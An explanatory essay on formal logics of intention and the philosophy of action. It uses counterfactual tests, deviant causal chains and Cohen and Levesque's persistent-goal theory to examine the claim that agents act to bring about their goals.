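# Counterfactuals in logics of intention and the claim that agents act to bring about their goals

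## What "agents act to bring about their goals" can mean

A logic of intention is a formal system for describing how the beliefs, goals and actions of an agent (a person, robot or program) are related. Much of the field draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who held that an intention is more than a strong desire: someone who intends to do something plans around it and does not reconsider without a reason. Computer scientists, partly for practical purposes, looked for a formal notation for these ideas. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) survey the results in *BDI Logics* (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention). Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, a standard reference since 1990, offer their principles both as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximation to a theory of human action.

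Informal accounts of such agents often rest on the statement that agents act to bring about their goals. This can be a claim about goals, that an agent with a goal will sooner or later do something about it, or a claim about acts, that whatever an agent does, it does for some goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger come close to the second claim in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, where they hold that an agent should not intend an action for its own sake, only for some outcome it desires. On either reading, the word "to" is ambiguous. The statement can report what the agent in fact believed, wanted and did over time, and any statement of this sort is here called a weak claim. More often the speaker means to explain the act by saying that the agent did it because it had the goal. This is the strong claim, and it involves counterfactuals, which are statements of what would have been the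 case had something been otherwise.

### Ann and the switch

Ann is sitting in a cold room and wants it warm. She knows that the switch by the door will start the heater, and nothing else within her reach gives heat. Her landlord has also asked her to test the switch. She presses it, and the room warms. All of this is true in each of four histories.

1. The wish. Ann presses because she wants warmth. The landlord's request has no hold on her, and she would not have got up for it.
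2. The timer. Everything is as in the wish history except that, unknown to Ann, a timer would have started the heater a moment later if she had not.
3. The request. Ann would like the room warm but would have put up with the cold. She gets up only because the landlord asked.
4. The habit. Ann presses the switch every evening at this hour. Her wish for warmth formed the habit in earlier winters and still sustains it: if she stopped caring about warmth, the habit would lapse. But her hand now goes to the switch whatever she thinks it will do, and she would press it even if she believed it dead.

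Three counterfactuals distinguish these histories. The outcome counterfactual is that if the agent had not done the act, the goal would not have come about. The goal counterfactual is that if the agent had not had the goal, it would not have done the act. The means counterfactual is that if the agent had believed that the act would not bring about the goal, it would not have done the act.

| History | Outcome counterfactual | Goal counterfactual | Means counterfactual |
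|---|---|---|---|
| The wish | true | true | true |
| The timer | false | true | true |
| The request | true | false | false |
| The habit | true | true | false |

With the timer in place, Ann's wish moves her to act and her press starts the heater, but the room would have warmed without her. This is overdetermination, where something else would have produced the same result anyway. Because of such cases, we can't simply equate "Ann caused the warmth" with "without Ann, no warmth", and definitions of causation are more elaborate than that test. In *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, which examines what in a history of actions caused a goal to come true, Liu (2025) reports that goals of the form "this or that" often cause trouble for such definitions.

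In the request history, by contrast, the warmth depends entirely on Ann, but she does not press in order to produce it. The outcome counterfactual is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the strong claim.

In the habit history, the goal counterfactual is true but the means counterfactual is false. Without her wish, Ann would not have the habit and so would not press the switch. But she would press it even if she believed it useless, so she is not pressing it as a way of getting warm. Her wish explains why she habitually presses the switch at this hour, but it is doubtful that she therefore presses it *to* warm the room. Someone who wants to rule the case out needs the means counterfactual.

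The table also assumes that, in the wish history, the landlord's request alone would not have led Ann to press the switch. If either motive would have been enough, she would have pressed it for the landlord even without the wish, and even if she had thought the switch was dead. The goal and means counterfactuals then both fail, although the wish may well have moved her. Motives can overdetermine an act just as a switch and a timer can overdetermine an outcome, so we can safely infer "she would not have done it otherwise" from "because she wanted it" only when no other motive would have been enough.

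### Possible worlds, and time as a line or a tree

Logicians usually model Ann's state of mind with possible worlds, which are complete ways for things to be. If Ann has no idea whether it is raining, it rains in some of the worlds compatible with her beliefs and not in others. She believes a statement p, written BEL(p), when p is true in every world compatible with her beliefs. Similarly, GOAL(p) holds when p is true in every world she has chosen to aim for. Creel and colleagues call this attitude choice, and Meyer and colleagues call it preference.

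Cohen and Levesque connect the two sets with a rule called realism, under which every world an agent aims for is one it believes possible. The rule keeps Ann from aiming for what she thinks cannot happen. It also makes everything she believes a goal. The worlds she aims for are all among her belief worlds, so if p holds in all her belief worlds, it holds in all the worlds she aims for. Cohen and Levesque accept a version of this consequence in *Speech Acts and Rationality*, a 1985 conference paper, and interpret it as the agent's acceptance of what it cannot change. They add that their operators describe what is implicit in an agent's beliefs and goals, whether or not the agent is actively thinking of it.

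GOAL alone is thus far too broad to represent what an agent is trying to bring about. Meyer and colleagues present the usual remedy, the achievement goal, which an agent has when she aims for p to be true eventually and believes that p is false now. Ann has the achievement goal of warmth in all four histories, but the definition doesn't require this goal to motivate her to act. In the request history, she believes that she is about to press the switch and that the room will warm, so by realism it warms in every world that she aims for. She would therefore have this achievement goal even if she were indifferent to the temperature.

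Time comes in next. In Cohen and Levesque's theory of 1990, as Creel and colleagues set it out, a world is a single line of events running endlessly into past and future; formally, it is a function that assigns a type of event to each whole number. The agent may be unsure which line is the actual one, but the actual line itself never forks. On such a line the record of Ann's evening comes to this:

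GOAL(eventually warm) and BEL(not warm now) and BEL(press happens, then warm) and (press happens, then warm)

The formula is true in all four histories. In each, Ann's beliefs allow for the same worlds, none of which contains a timer, she aims for the same worlds, and the events happen in the same order. But "Ann pressed because she wanted the room warm" is true in the wish history and false in the request history. Since the record is the same in both, it does not entail that sentence, so the strong claim goes beyond the record. Rearranging the same ingredients would not change this, because any statement whose truth depends on them alone must be true in both histories or false in both.

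If a longer record showed that Ann stayed in her chair on every cold evening when the landlord had asked for nothing, an observer would have good evidence that she acts because of the request. This would support the counterfactual that she would have stayed in her chair tonight without the request, but someone could accept the whole record and still hold that tonight was an exception.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, model each world as a tree instead, with one past and a branching future. Each branch has a label for the event that leads along it, and a fork represents a choice open to the agent. A statement about the future is optional if it is true on at least one branch from the present moment, and inevitable if it is true on all of them. This separates an agent's options from its ignorance. If Ann suspected there might be a timer, she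 would consider two trees possible, one with the timer and one without, and each would have its own fork between pressing and sitting still. Rao and Georgeff compare this with a decision tree, in which the arcs from a chance node correspond to different worlds and the arcs from a decision node correspond to branches within one world. They also mark failed attempts separately, because trying to rob a bank and failing leaves the world in a different state from never trying. So "had Ann not pressed" and "had her press failed" concern different branches.

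A tree lets us distinguish the wish history from the timer history. Just before the press, the wish history's tree has a branch on which Ann sits still and the room stays cold, whereas in the timer history the room warms on that branch too. This comes close to the outcome counterfactual, but it doesn't help with the goal counterfactual, because Ann has the same desire for warmth and the same beliefs at the start of every branch from that fork. To find a case where Ann lacks the wish, we have to look to an earlier fork or another tree, and we need a rule for choosing the right place.

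### Why "if" is not enough

The simplest way to write a counterfactual would be with the material conditional, the "if" of elementary logic. "If not p then q" is then equivalent to "p or q", so it is true whenever p is true, whether or not q is.

If the three counterfactuals are read as material conditionals, every entry in the table becomes "true". Ann presses the switch in all four histories, so "if Ann does not press, the room stays cold" is true in all four, including the timer history. So is "if Ann does not press, the room warms", and so is any other conditional with the same antecedent. Ann also wants warmth and believes the switch works in all four histories, so "if Ann does not want warmth, she does not press" and the corresponding conditional about her belief are true as well.

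Conditionals that behave this way appear in the logics of action themselves. Meyer and colleagues restate Cohen and Levesque's theory with an operator written Happ, where "Happ press, warm" means that the press is about to happen and that the room is warm afterwards. They use it to define a second operator, IfHapp. "IfHapp wait, cold" is false if Ann waits and the room is not cold afterwards, and true otherwise. In a world where she presses and does not wait, "IfHapp wait, cold" and "IfHapp wait, warm" are therefore both trivially true. The same chapter has another pair of operators for possible, as opposed to actual, actions. One of these, After, covers all the ways an action could turn out, whether or not anybody performs it. "After waiting, cold" can be true in the wish history and false in the timer history, as it should be. This requires a model in which more than one next state is possible.

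Another repair is to require that the conditional hold whatever happens. In their 1985 paper, Cohen and Levesque treat courses of events as paths through a tree of possible acts, and they write ALWAYS(p) when p remains true whatever happens. They have good reason to want this. If an agent aims for p and "if p then q" is true now, they observe, we cannot conclude that the agent aims for q, even if the agent believes the conditional, because some act could make it false. We can conclude it if the agent believes that the conditional always holds.

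However, ALWAYS is too strong as a reading of the outcome counterfactual. In one possible course of events, Ann stays in her chair and a visitor walks in and presses the switch, so it is not always the case that the room stays cold if Ann does not press. Yet no visitor was nearby in the wish history, and "had Ann not pressed, the room would have stayed cold" is true there. The counterfactual depends on more than the actual course of events, but not on every possible one.

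### The closest worlds

Robert Stalnaker, in *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968), and David Lewis, in *Counterfactuals* (1973), worked out the standard way of fixing that middle ground. Suppose that we can rank worlds by how much they resemble the actual one. In its simplest form the account is this:

The counterfactual "If p had been true, q would have been true" holds if, among the worlds where p is true, q is true in those closest to the actual world.

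Among the worlds where Ann does not press, the outcome counterfactual depends only on those most like the actual world. In the wish history, the heater, the weather and the landlord are the same in these worlds as in the actual one, there is no visitor, and the room stays cold. In the timer history, these worlds still contain the timer, so the room warms. The visitor's world is possible in both histories, but it is less like the actual world, so it does not affect the answer.

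This explains why adding a condition to the "if" part of a true counterfactual can make it false, which cannot happen with the material conditional or ALWAYS. In the wish history, "If Ann had not pressed, the room would have stayed cold" is true, but "If Ann had not pressed and a visitor had pressed instead, the room would have stayed cold" is false, because the added condition changes which worlds we consider.

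Stalnaker assumed that there is always exactly one closest world. Lewis allowed ties, and also endless series of ever closer worlds. Suppose that if Ann had not pressed, she might as easily have dozed as read. Lewis's account then makes it false that she would have dozed and also false that she would have read, whereas on Stalnaker's account one of the two must be true, even if nothing determines which. The two accounts agree about the temperature of the room, which would have been the same whether she dozed or read.

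The difficulty now lies in ranking the worlds. For the goal counterfactual in the habit history, we could consider a world where Ann's wish vanished a second before she reached out. She still has the habit there, so she presses. We could also consider a world where she has not cared about warmth for months, so the habit has lapsed and she does not press. Lewis later favoured rankings on which the closest worlds match the actual one until shortly before the supposed change, which favours the first world. The "true" in the table therefore depends on reading "had she not had the goal" as being about a standing wish that has been absent long enough for the habit to lapse.

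Ortiz, in *CLiFF Notes*, a collection of research summaries from the University of Pennsylvania, calls the general difficulty the preference problem for counterfactuals. He proposes to order worlds by actions, facts, defaults and time, and argues that the agent's own intentions further limit which worlds count as closest. If Ann's room also had a gas stove, then in the closest worlds where she still intends to get warm but does not press the switch, she lights the stove and still gets warm, so the outcome counterfactual is false. The original story avoids this by making the switch the only source of heat. The more firmly an agent holds a goal, the less the result may depend on any single act, because the agent will find another way. Treating the outcome counterfactual as the mark of acting for a goal would therefore give the wrong answer about the most committed agents.

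The logic also has to specify the ranking separately, because a model with only beliefs, goals and a sequence of events does not determine it. Two people who agree on everything in the record may still disagree about the ranking.

### From the weakest claim to the strongest

The weakest reading of "agents act to bring about their goals" is that goals come true under suitable conditions. Cohen and Levesque proved a theorem of this kind about persistent goals, which an agent keeps until it believes them achieved or impossible. The theorem is that a persistent goal comes about if the agent is competent about it (the goal is true whenever the agent believes it is) and does not come to believe it impossible before dropping it. Creel and colleagues report an objection by the computer scientist Munindar Singh that the agent need not do anything to bring the goal about. For example, Ann could just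 wait for the timer to start the heater.

A stronger claim is that the agent has the goal, does something, and the goal comes true afterwards. A still stronger claim adds that the agent believed, when it acted, that its act would have this result. Each of these claims entails the ones before it, but all are weak, and all hold in each of Ann's four histories. Requiring the goal to be persistent does not change that. Meyer and colleagues give a simplified version of Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention, on which an agent intends p if it has the persistent goal that p and believes that it will at some point bring p about by its own act. Before the press, Ann satisfies this definition as fully in the request history as in the wish history.

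From this point on, the claims can't be ranked in a single order of strength. The act made a difference to the outcome in the wish, request and habit histories, while the goal made a difference to the act in the wish, timer and habit histories, so neither claim implies the other. The goal and means counterfactuals are both true only in the wish and timer histories, the two in which most people would say without hesitation that Ann pressed the switch to warm the room. All three claims are true only in the wish history, because in the timer history the act made no difference to the outcome.

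The strong claim is about why the agent acted, and it is not equivalent to these counterfactuals combined. It implies some of them when there is no backup motive or heater. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a reason explains an act only if it causes the act, and the timer example shows that a cause can produce its effect even when the corresponding counterfactual is false.

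## Acting for a reason in philosophy, 1957 to 1987

Few philosophers in 1963 agreed with Davidson that reasons cause actions. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the debate, many were sure that a reason for acting could not cause anything, and Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus. The older view owed much to Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose student Elizabeth Anscombe developed her own version of it in *Intention* (1957), the short book that began the modern discussion.

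### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe held that intentional actions are those to which a certain question "Why?" applies, the one that asks for a reason for acting. If someone asks Ann why she is pressing the switch, she can give such a reason by saying "to warm the room". If someone asks why she jumped when a door slammed, she can only say what startled her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) notes that the question also applies to idle acts, which the agent does intentionally but for no particular reason. Such acts are a difficulty for the claim that agents do everything for some further goal.

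On this view, "intentional" refers to a form of description of events, not to an extra event inside the agent, and the phrase "in order to" is typical of that form. Compagno (2024), in *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, quotes the passage as the starting point for a method of inferring intentions from data. The encyclopedia adapts a case of Anscombe's that shows why descriptions matter. A man employed to pump water into a house learns that the water is poisoned and goes on pumping. He pumps in order to earn his pay, not in order to poison the people inside, although he knows that he is poisoning them. The means counterfactual separates his purpose from this known effect, because he would have stopped if he had believed that pumping would earn him nothing, but would have carried on if he had believed the water harmless.

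Anscombe comes close to the counterfactuals when she remarks that if someone does P so that Q will happen, then telling him that Q won't happen even if he does P, or that it will happen whether or not he does P, in some way contradicts his intention. The second statement amounts to denying the outcome counterfactual. But an agent can still have the intention when a hidden timer would bring about the goal anyway, as long as he doesn't know about the timer. The remark therefore makes best sense as a condition on the agent's beliefs: he must believe that the goal depends on his act. Ann believes this both when she presses the switch for warmth and when she presses it only because the landlord asked, so the belief doesn't determine which of her reasons she acted on.

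A causal link between a reason and an act might settle whether the agent acted for that reason, but Anscombe denied that an intention causes the act that carries it out.

### Having a reason and acting for it

Davidson agreed that an act is intentional only under some descriptions. In his 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001), a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and alerts a prowler he doesn't know about. These are four descriptions of one action. His wish to have the light on explains why he flipped the switch, but he had no reason for alerting the prowler.

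In Davidson's account, a primary reason explains an act. It consists of the agent's favourable attitude towards acts with a certain property and the agent's belief that this act, under the description in question, has that property. The attitude may be a desire, but it may also be a sense of duty or a passing whim.

The argument for causation starts from a gap in this account. A man who wants to lose weight and thinks that exercise will help may exercise only to keep a friend company. He has a primary reason for exercising, but it isn't the reason why he does it. "He exercised because he wanted to lose weight" therefore means more than "he exercised and he wanted to lose weight", and Davidson proposes that the difference is that the primary reason caused the act.

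Davidson's opponents thought they could explain the "because" in "he acted because he had this reason" without appealing to causes. A. I. Melden discussed a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. On this view, we understand the movement once we see it as signalling, which we can do because we know that the driver is coming to a turn and knows the rules of the road. Davidson replies that a driver in the same setting could have a reason to signal and raise his arm, but do so for some other reason, such as to wave to a friend.

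Davidson's argument for the causal account is more a challenge than a proof, since he says the account is the best one available "failing a satisfactory alternative". Speaks (2004), in the lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, likewise takes the main argument to be that there is no real alternative. The goal counterfactual looks like an alternative. Perhaps "he exercised because he wanted to lose weight" just means that he would not have exercised if he hadn't wanted to lose weight.

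Davidson's own theory connects causes with counterfactuals only indirectly. He holds that one event causes another only if some causal law covers the two, and that causal laws support counterfactuals. But the law need not use the words we use to describe the events. If a hurricane causes a catastrophe, the laws that would let us predict the damage precisely do not refer to hurricanes or catastrophes. Similarly, the law behind an act may be neurological or physical and not refer to wants. So even if the man's wish did cause his exercise, we can't tell from that law what he would have done without the wish.

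One could also build the connection into the meaning of "want". Wanting the light on would then mean that one would do anything one believed would turn it on. A want and a belief would together entail the act, just as being soluble and being in water entail dissolving. Davidson rejects this definition because wants are also evident in feelings and in acts that those wants give no reason for.

Davidson returned to the question in a 1973 essay, which discusses a law proposed by Paul Churchland. In simplified form, the law is that a person performs an act if he wants a result, believes that the act is a way to get it and that there is no better way, has no overriding want, and knows how to do the act and is able to. Davidson objects that an agent can meet all these conditions and still fail to put the want and the belief together. People do not draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs,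 and we have no better grounds to suppose that they act on every reason they have. This counts against the claim that people always act to bring about their goals, though someone designing an artificial agent can still adopt the claim as a requirement.

### Deviant causal chains

By then it was also clear that a causal link between reason and act is not enough to make the act intentional. Roderick Chisholm gave the best-known example in 1966. A man wants to kill his uncle to inherit a fortune. While he is driving, the thought upsets him so badly that he runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. His desire caused him to kill his uncle, but he did not do so intentionally. Philosophers call the path from his desire to the death a deviant causal chain.

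The goal counterfactual is true of the nephew, because if he had not wanted his uncle dead, he would have driven calmly and the pedestrian would have lived. The outcome counterfactual is also true if nobody else was about to kill the uncle. So these two together do not make an act intentional. The means counterfactual excludes the case because it is false of the nephew. He took the pedestrian for a stranger, and would still have hit him if he had been certain that this would not kill his uncle.

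However, another example passes all three tests. In Davidson's 1973 essay, a climber is holding a second man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows he could do this by loosening his hold. This want and this belief so unnerve him that he loosens his hold without choosing to. If he had not had the want, he would have stayed calm and held on. If he had believed that a second rope secured the other man, so that letting go would not relieve him of the weight, the idea would not have frightened him and he would have held on. And if he had held on, he would still have had the weight. All three counterfactuals are true, but he did not let go in order to be rid of the weight, so even together they are not sufficient for the strong claim.

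David Armstrong tried to exclude deviant chains by comparing what happened with the agent's plan. In an example by Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man had reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire the gun and that the bullet would hit and kill the victim. Armstrong required the result to come about at least roughly in the way the agent had worked out, which excludes both this case and the nephew's accident.

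Davidson doubted that requiring events to match the agent's plan could deal with the climber, whose want and belief unnerve him and so make him loosen his hold. The trouble occurs between his state of mind and the movement of his hand, and once the hand opens, everything goes as he had pictured it. Adding that his want and belief must first produce a want to loosen his hold doesn't help, because that second want could also loosen it by unnerving him. Replacing wants with intentions doesn't help either. In the encyclopedia's example, someone intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, becomes nervous because of this intention, and shakes.

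By 1978 Davidson's account was that someone acts with a certain intention if attitudes and beliefs that make the act reasonable cause it "in the right way". He called the account incomplete and unsatisfactory, and he had already written that he despaired of spelling out the right way. Speaks asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'. The objection has some force, since Davidson had complained that Melden left the word unexplained. But Davidson's account is still more informative than Melden's, because it at least lets us distinguish a man who exercises to lose weight from one who exercises only to keep a friend company.

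Others were more hopeful. John Searle wrote in 1983 (quoted by Compagno) that in all the deviant cases he had seen, either the content of the intention did not do the causing, or the connection was not regular enough for anyone to plan on it, as in the wild pigs case. McDonnell argues in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains* that three well-known examples break Stephen Yablo's rule of proportionality, under which a cause must be specific enough for its effect but no more specific than that.

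Speaks mentions a further proposal, that in a simple bodily act the agent must keep guiding the movement. Someone who lets go of a rope on purpose will open his hand further if the rope catches on a finger, whereas the frightened climber won't. Guidance seems to me the right place to look for the difference, but it is partly a matter of what the agent would do if the movement went wrong, so the proposal adds another counterfactual to the list.

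### Backups for the result and for the act

Georg Henrik von Wright instead explained causation through action. On his account, p is a cause of q if we could bring q about by doing p, or prevent q by suppressing p. He accepted that action must therefore be as basic a concept as causation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability*.

In *Causality and Determinism*, from 1972, von Wright held that to act is to interfere with the course of the world, and so to make something true that would not otherwise have come true at that stage of its history. To say that someone has murdered a man is to say explicitly that, thanks to an agent, the man is now dead, and to imply that he would otherwise still be alive. Von Wright called this implied contrast "the counterfactual element involved in action". It resembles the outcome counterfactual, but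 it concerns the result of the act whether or not the agent was aiming at it, so it also applies to the man who alerts the prowler.

The words "at that stage" matter because Ann's timer would have started the heater a moment later, so at the moment she pressed, the heater would still have been off without her. But a second gunman might have been ready to fire at the same instant if the murderer had held back. The victim would then have been dead at the same stage anyway, yet the murderer killed him. Von Wright's contrast is usually present when someone acts, but this case suggests that it isn't always.

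Harry Frankfurt's 1969 cases include a backup for the act itself. He used them to argue against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In the best-known version, Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and is ready to make him do it if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for reasons of his own, and Black never steps in. It seems plain that Jones acted for those reasons. But if he had lacked them, Black would have made him do the same thing, so the goal counterfactual is false. The means counterfactual is also false, because if Jones had thought the act useless for his purpose, he would have been about to decide against it, and Black would have intervened. So neither counterfactual is necessary for the strong claim.

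In his 1973 essay, Davidson replies by describing the act more specifically. If Black had forced the movement, Jones would not have performed it intentionally. Whether Jones does it intentionally therefore depends on his reasons, even if the movement would have happened anyway. This restores a true counterfactual, but Davidson points out that it is a logical truth and so adds nothing to the analysis. We can't use it to explain what acting intentionally is, because it already contains "intentionally".

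The description may need to be even more specific. If Black would have used a threat, Jones would have given in to it intentionally, though for a different reason. We would then have to say that without his original goal, Jones would not have done the act *for that goal*, which is true of anyone and so tells us nothing about him.

Another reply keeps the description of the act and holds fixed the fact that Black did nothing. If we then take away Jones's own reasons, he doesn't act, and the goal counterfactual is true again. But we are no longer considering the closest worlds. Black was watching and ready, so a world where Jones lacks his reasons and Black still does nothing is rather distant. Anyone who gives this reply needs a rule for which facts to hold fixed.

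It also works only if the backup plays no part in causing the action. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to have him out of the way. If both motives contributed and either would have been enough, there is no inactive backup to hold fixed, and the goal counterfactual stays false. The same could happen with Ann's wish and the landlord's request.

### Intentions as parts of plans

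All these cases concern people who have already acted. In 1963 Davidson thought that an account of acting with an intention would make other kinds of intention easy to explain, and that "the intention with which he did it" doesn't refer to a state of mind. He changed his view in his 1978 essay. Someone may intend to build a squirrel house and never take a step towards building it, so there must be a state of intending that can exist without any act.

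Bratman made intention the centre of his theory. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) begins with intentions for the future, whereas Anscombe had treated intentional action as the basic case. He argues that people are planning creatures, and that intentions are typically parts of the plans by which they coordinate what they do over time and with one another. When two options are equally attractive given everything a person wants and believes, she may still settle on one, and her intention then guides what she does next. Bratman concludes that an intention is a distinct state, not a combination of desires and beliefs.

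In the theory Michael Bratman developed in a 1987 book, intentions have three roles that the later logics tried to capture. First, they raise the question of means. Someone who intends to finish a paper today has to work out how, whereas someone who would merely like to finish it does not. Second, they rule out conflicting plans. Bratman says he can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish his paper today, even though he knows he can't do both. He could not rationally *intend* both, because it should be possible for all of a person's intentions to succeed together if her beliefs are true. Third, an agent with an intention keeps track of whether her attempt is working, and normally tries again if it fails.

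The second role has a surprising consequence, which Bratman illustrates with a player who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. Both games are difficult, and he knows they are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. Trying for both is still sensible, because it improves his chance of hitting one. Suppose he hits the first target by skill, as he was trying to, and so hits it intentionally. If this meant he had intended to hit it, then by symmetry he also intended to hit the second, and he would have had two intentions that he knew could not both succeed. That would have been irrational, but he was not being irrational. Bratman concludes that doing something intentionally requires intending something, but not necessarily that very thing. A logic that correctly describes what agents intend may therefore not settle which of their acts are intentional.

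The games also illustrate the third role, tracking success. The player watches the target as he steers and stops when he sees that he has hit it. If he misses and tries again, an observer can see this role in his behavior, but if he hits the target at the first attempt, the claim that he would have tried again after a miss is a counterfactual.

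## Cohen and Levesque's theory of persistent goals, 1986 to 1990

A logic of intention has to account for an agent's readiness to try again after a failure, even if the agent never fails. Cohen and Levesque address this readiness by describing when an agent gives up a goal. They treat an intention as a special kind of goal that the agent keeps under certain conditions, and define it using only belief, goal, action and time. The course slides *Intentionality* therefore call the theory a reduction of intention to choice. Rao and Georgeff instead give intention its own operator.

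Cohen and Levesque needed an account of intending before they could develop a theory of speech acts, according to *Cohen and Levesque*, an overview from Oxford's computer science department. They first published their theory in a 1986 collection on reasoning about actions and plans, and the paper appeared again as *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* in 1990. In the paper's abstract, they explain that they specify how an agent is committed to its goals by making explicit the conditions under which it can drop them.

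### A world as one line of events

Creel and colleagues describe a model of the theory as containing objects, agents, types of event, and a rule for which agent performs which event. It also contains a set of possible courses of events, each linear and endless. Two relations give the courses that each agent considers possible at each moment and the courses that it aims for. An assignment fixes which basic statements are true at each moment of each course.

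BEL(p) is true at a moment if p is true at that same moment in every course the agent then considers possible. (The formulas omit the agent's name because there is only one agent.) Because the moments compared always have the same number, the agent always knows what time it is. It also knows what it does and doesn't believe. Its beliefs never contradict each other, but they may be false. GOAL(p) works the same way for the courses the agent aims for. There must always be at least one such course, and by realism the agent must consider it possible.

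These conditions already give one of the results that Bratman wanted. The player of his two linked video games knows that he can't hit both targets, so he doesn't hit both in any course he considers possible, and therefore not in any course he aims for. If he had both hits as goals, he would hit both in every course he aims for. So he can't have both as goals, although he can still try for both.

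HAPPENS(a) is true if the action a comes next, and DONE(a) is true if a has just finished. A semicolon joins two actions in sequence. A question mark turns a statement into a test, which takes no time and succeeds only if the statement is true. "HAPPENS(press; warm?)" therefore means that the press comes next and that the room is warm when the press ends. Suppose Ann presses the switch between moments 0 and 1 and reads a page between moments 1 and 2. HAPPENS(press) is true at moment 0, and DONE(press) is true at moment 1. At moment 2, DONE(press) is false because the action that has just finished is reading.

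"Eventually p" means that p is true now or at some later moment on the line, and "never p" means that it is not. To describe something that is still to come, Cohen and Levesque define a further operator:

LATER(p) = not p, and eventually p

Because time does not branch in the theory, "never p" concerns only what will in fact happen. The theory also uses "never p" to express that p is impossible, so an agent "believes p impossible" when it believes that p will not be true from now on. Someone who could easily learn Greek but is certain that she never will therefore counts as believing that learning Greek is impossible.

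### Goals that persist

With LATER, the achievement goal becomes:

A-GOAL(p) = GOAL(LATER p) and BEL(not p)

The agent believes that p is false now, and in every course the agent aims for, p is false now and true at some later moment. A persistent goal adds a condition on when the agent may stop aiming for p. Stating this condition requires one more operator, BEFORE(q, r), which means that if r ever comes true, q comes true first or at the same moment. If r never comes true, BEFORE(q, r) is true.

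P-GOAL(p) = A-GOAL(p) and BEFORE( BEL(p) or BEL(never p), not GOAL(LATER p) )

In words, the agent has p as an achievement goal and will not stop aiming for p until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

Either belief also forces the agent to drop the goal. If Ann believes the room is warm now, it is warm now in every course she considers possible, and so in every course she aims for. None of these courses has the room cold now and warm later, so GOAL(LATER warm) is false. The same reasoning applies if she believes the room will never be warm. An agent therefore drops a persistent goal exactly when it first has either belief. Confidence that p will be true later does not end the goal. This matters for Drew McDermott's Little Nell problem, in which a planner that is sure of success seems to lose its reason to act.

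In Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent either believes a sentence or does not. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2008), in *Beyond Belief*, explain that models of this kind have no degrees of belief, and they add probabilities before they turn to intention. Without degrees, an agent with a persistent goal p has to keep it even if success looks extremely unlikely, as long as the agent does not believe that p will never be true.

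A more serious difficulty is that the definition covers only what actually happens. Suppose two people each telephone a shop and get through at the first attempt. If the line had been busy, the first would have redialled all afternoon, while the second would have given up immediately. Each had the goal of speaking to the shop and kept it until he believed he had achieved it, so each had a persistent goal. Yet we would say that only the first was committed, because only he would have kept trying if the line had been busy. The abstract refers to the conditions under which an agent *can* drop its goals, but the formula describes only when it *does* drop them.

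The theory's purpose provides a partial defence. James Creel (2005), in a master's thesis with the same title as the later paper with Menzel and Ioerger, stresses that Cohen and Levesque meant it as a specification for designing artificial agents, not as a logic for agents to reason about one another's minds. Creel cites applications in industrial robotics and in STEAM, a system for teamwork among programs. A designer who adopts the specification requires every goal of a certain kind to be persistent in every run of the program. A program that gives up after one engaged tone then violates the specification in runs where the line is busy, even if it complies in the others. The requirement therefore covers what the program would do if the line were busy, but only because the designer applies the formula to every run. An observer who has only one run cannot use the formula to tell the two callers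 apart.

### The persistence theorem

Cohen and Levesque's theorem, called "From persistence to eventualities", gives conditions under which persistent goals come true. It has three premises:

- The agent now has the persistent goal that p.
- The agent is always competent about p, so p is true whenever the agent believes it.
- The agent does not come to believe that p will never be true before it drops the goal.

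Cohen and Levesque also make a general assumption, known as "no infinite persistence", that an agent does not keep such a goal forever. They then prove in four steps that p is eventually true.

1. By the general assumption, there is a moment when the agent no longer aims for p. Moments are whole numbers, so there is a first such moment after now. Call it m.
2. By the definition of a persistent goal, the agent believes by moment m either that p is true or that p will never be true.
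3. The third premise excludes the belief that p will never be true, so at some moment up to m the agent believes that p is true.
4. By competence, p is true at that moment.

The general assumption is not needed if we write the third premise with the operator above, as "not BEFORE( BEL(never p), not GOAL(LATER p) )". BEFORE is true whenever the agent never drops the goal, so denying BEFORE implies that the agent drops the goal at some point. The assumption is needed if the third premise is only that the agent never believes p hopeless, because the agent might then keep the goal forever.

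No premise is about an action. Suppose Ann has the persistent goal that it snow. She believes it is snowing only when she sees snow, so she is competent about whether it is snowing, and she never concludes that it will never snow again. She must eventually stop aiming for snow. It follows that it will snow, even though she only sits by the window.

If it never snows again, at least one of the theorem's assumptions is false. Ann might lose interest without a reason, in which case her goal was not persistent. She might conclude that it will never snow, mistake falling ash for snow, or go on hoping forever. The assumptions rule out all of these cases, and so exclude every course of events without snow. The proof is therefore valid despite Singh's objection that the agent need not act, but it gives no reason to think that the goal helps to bring p about.

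The theorem therefore establishes the weak claim that persistent goals come true under these conditions. When the goal is to have done something, the theorem also implies that the agent acts. Suppose Ann has the persistent goal of having just pressed the switch, is always right about whether she has just pressed it, and never comes to believe that she never will. Then she presses it at some point, since nobody else can make it true that *she* has just pressed it. This is closer to "agents act to bring about their goals", but it leaves open why she presses the switch. If a draught makes her stumble and her hand lands on the switch, she has pressed it and the conclusion is true.

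### Why the models leave counterfactuals out

A Cohen–Levesque model does not rank possible courses of events by their closeness to the actual one, and evaluating a counterfactual requires such a ranking. The model may include one course in which Ann sits still and the room stays cold, and another in which she sits still and a visitor switches on the heater, but nothing in it makes either course closer.

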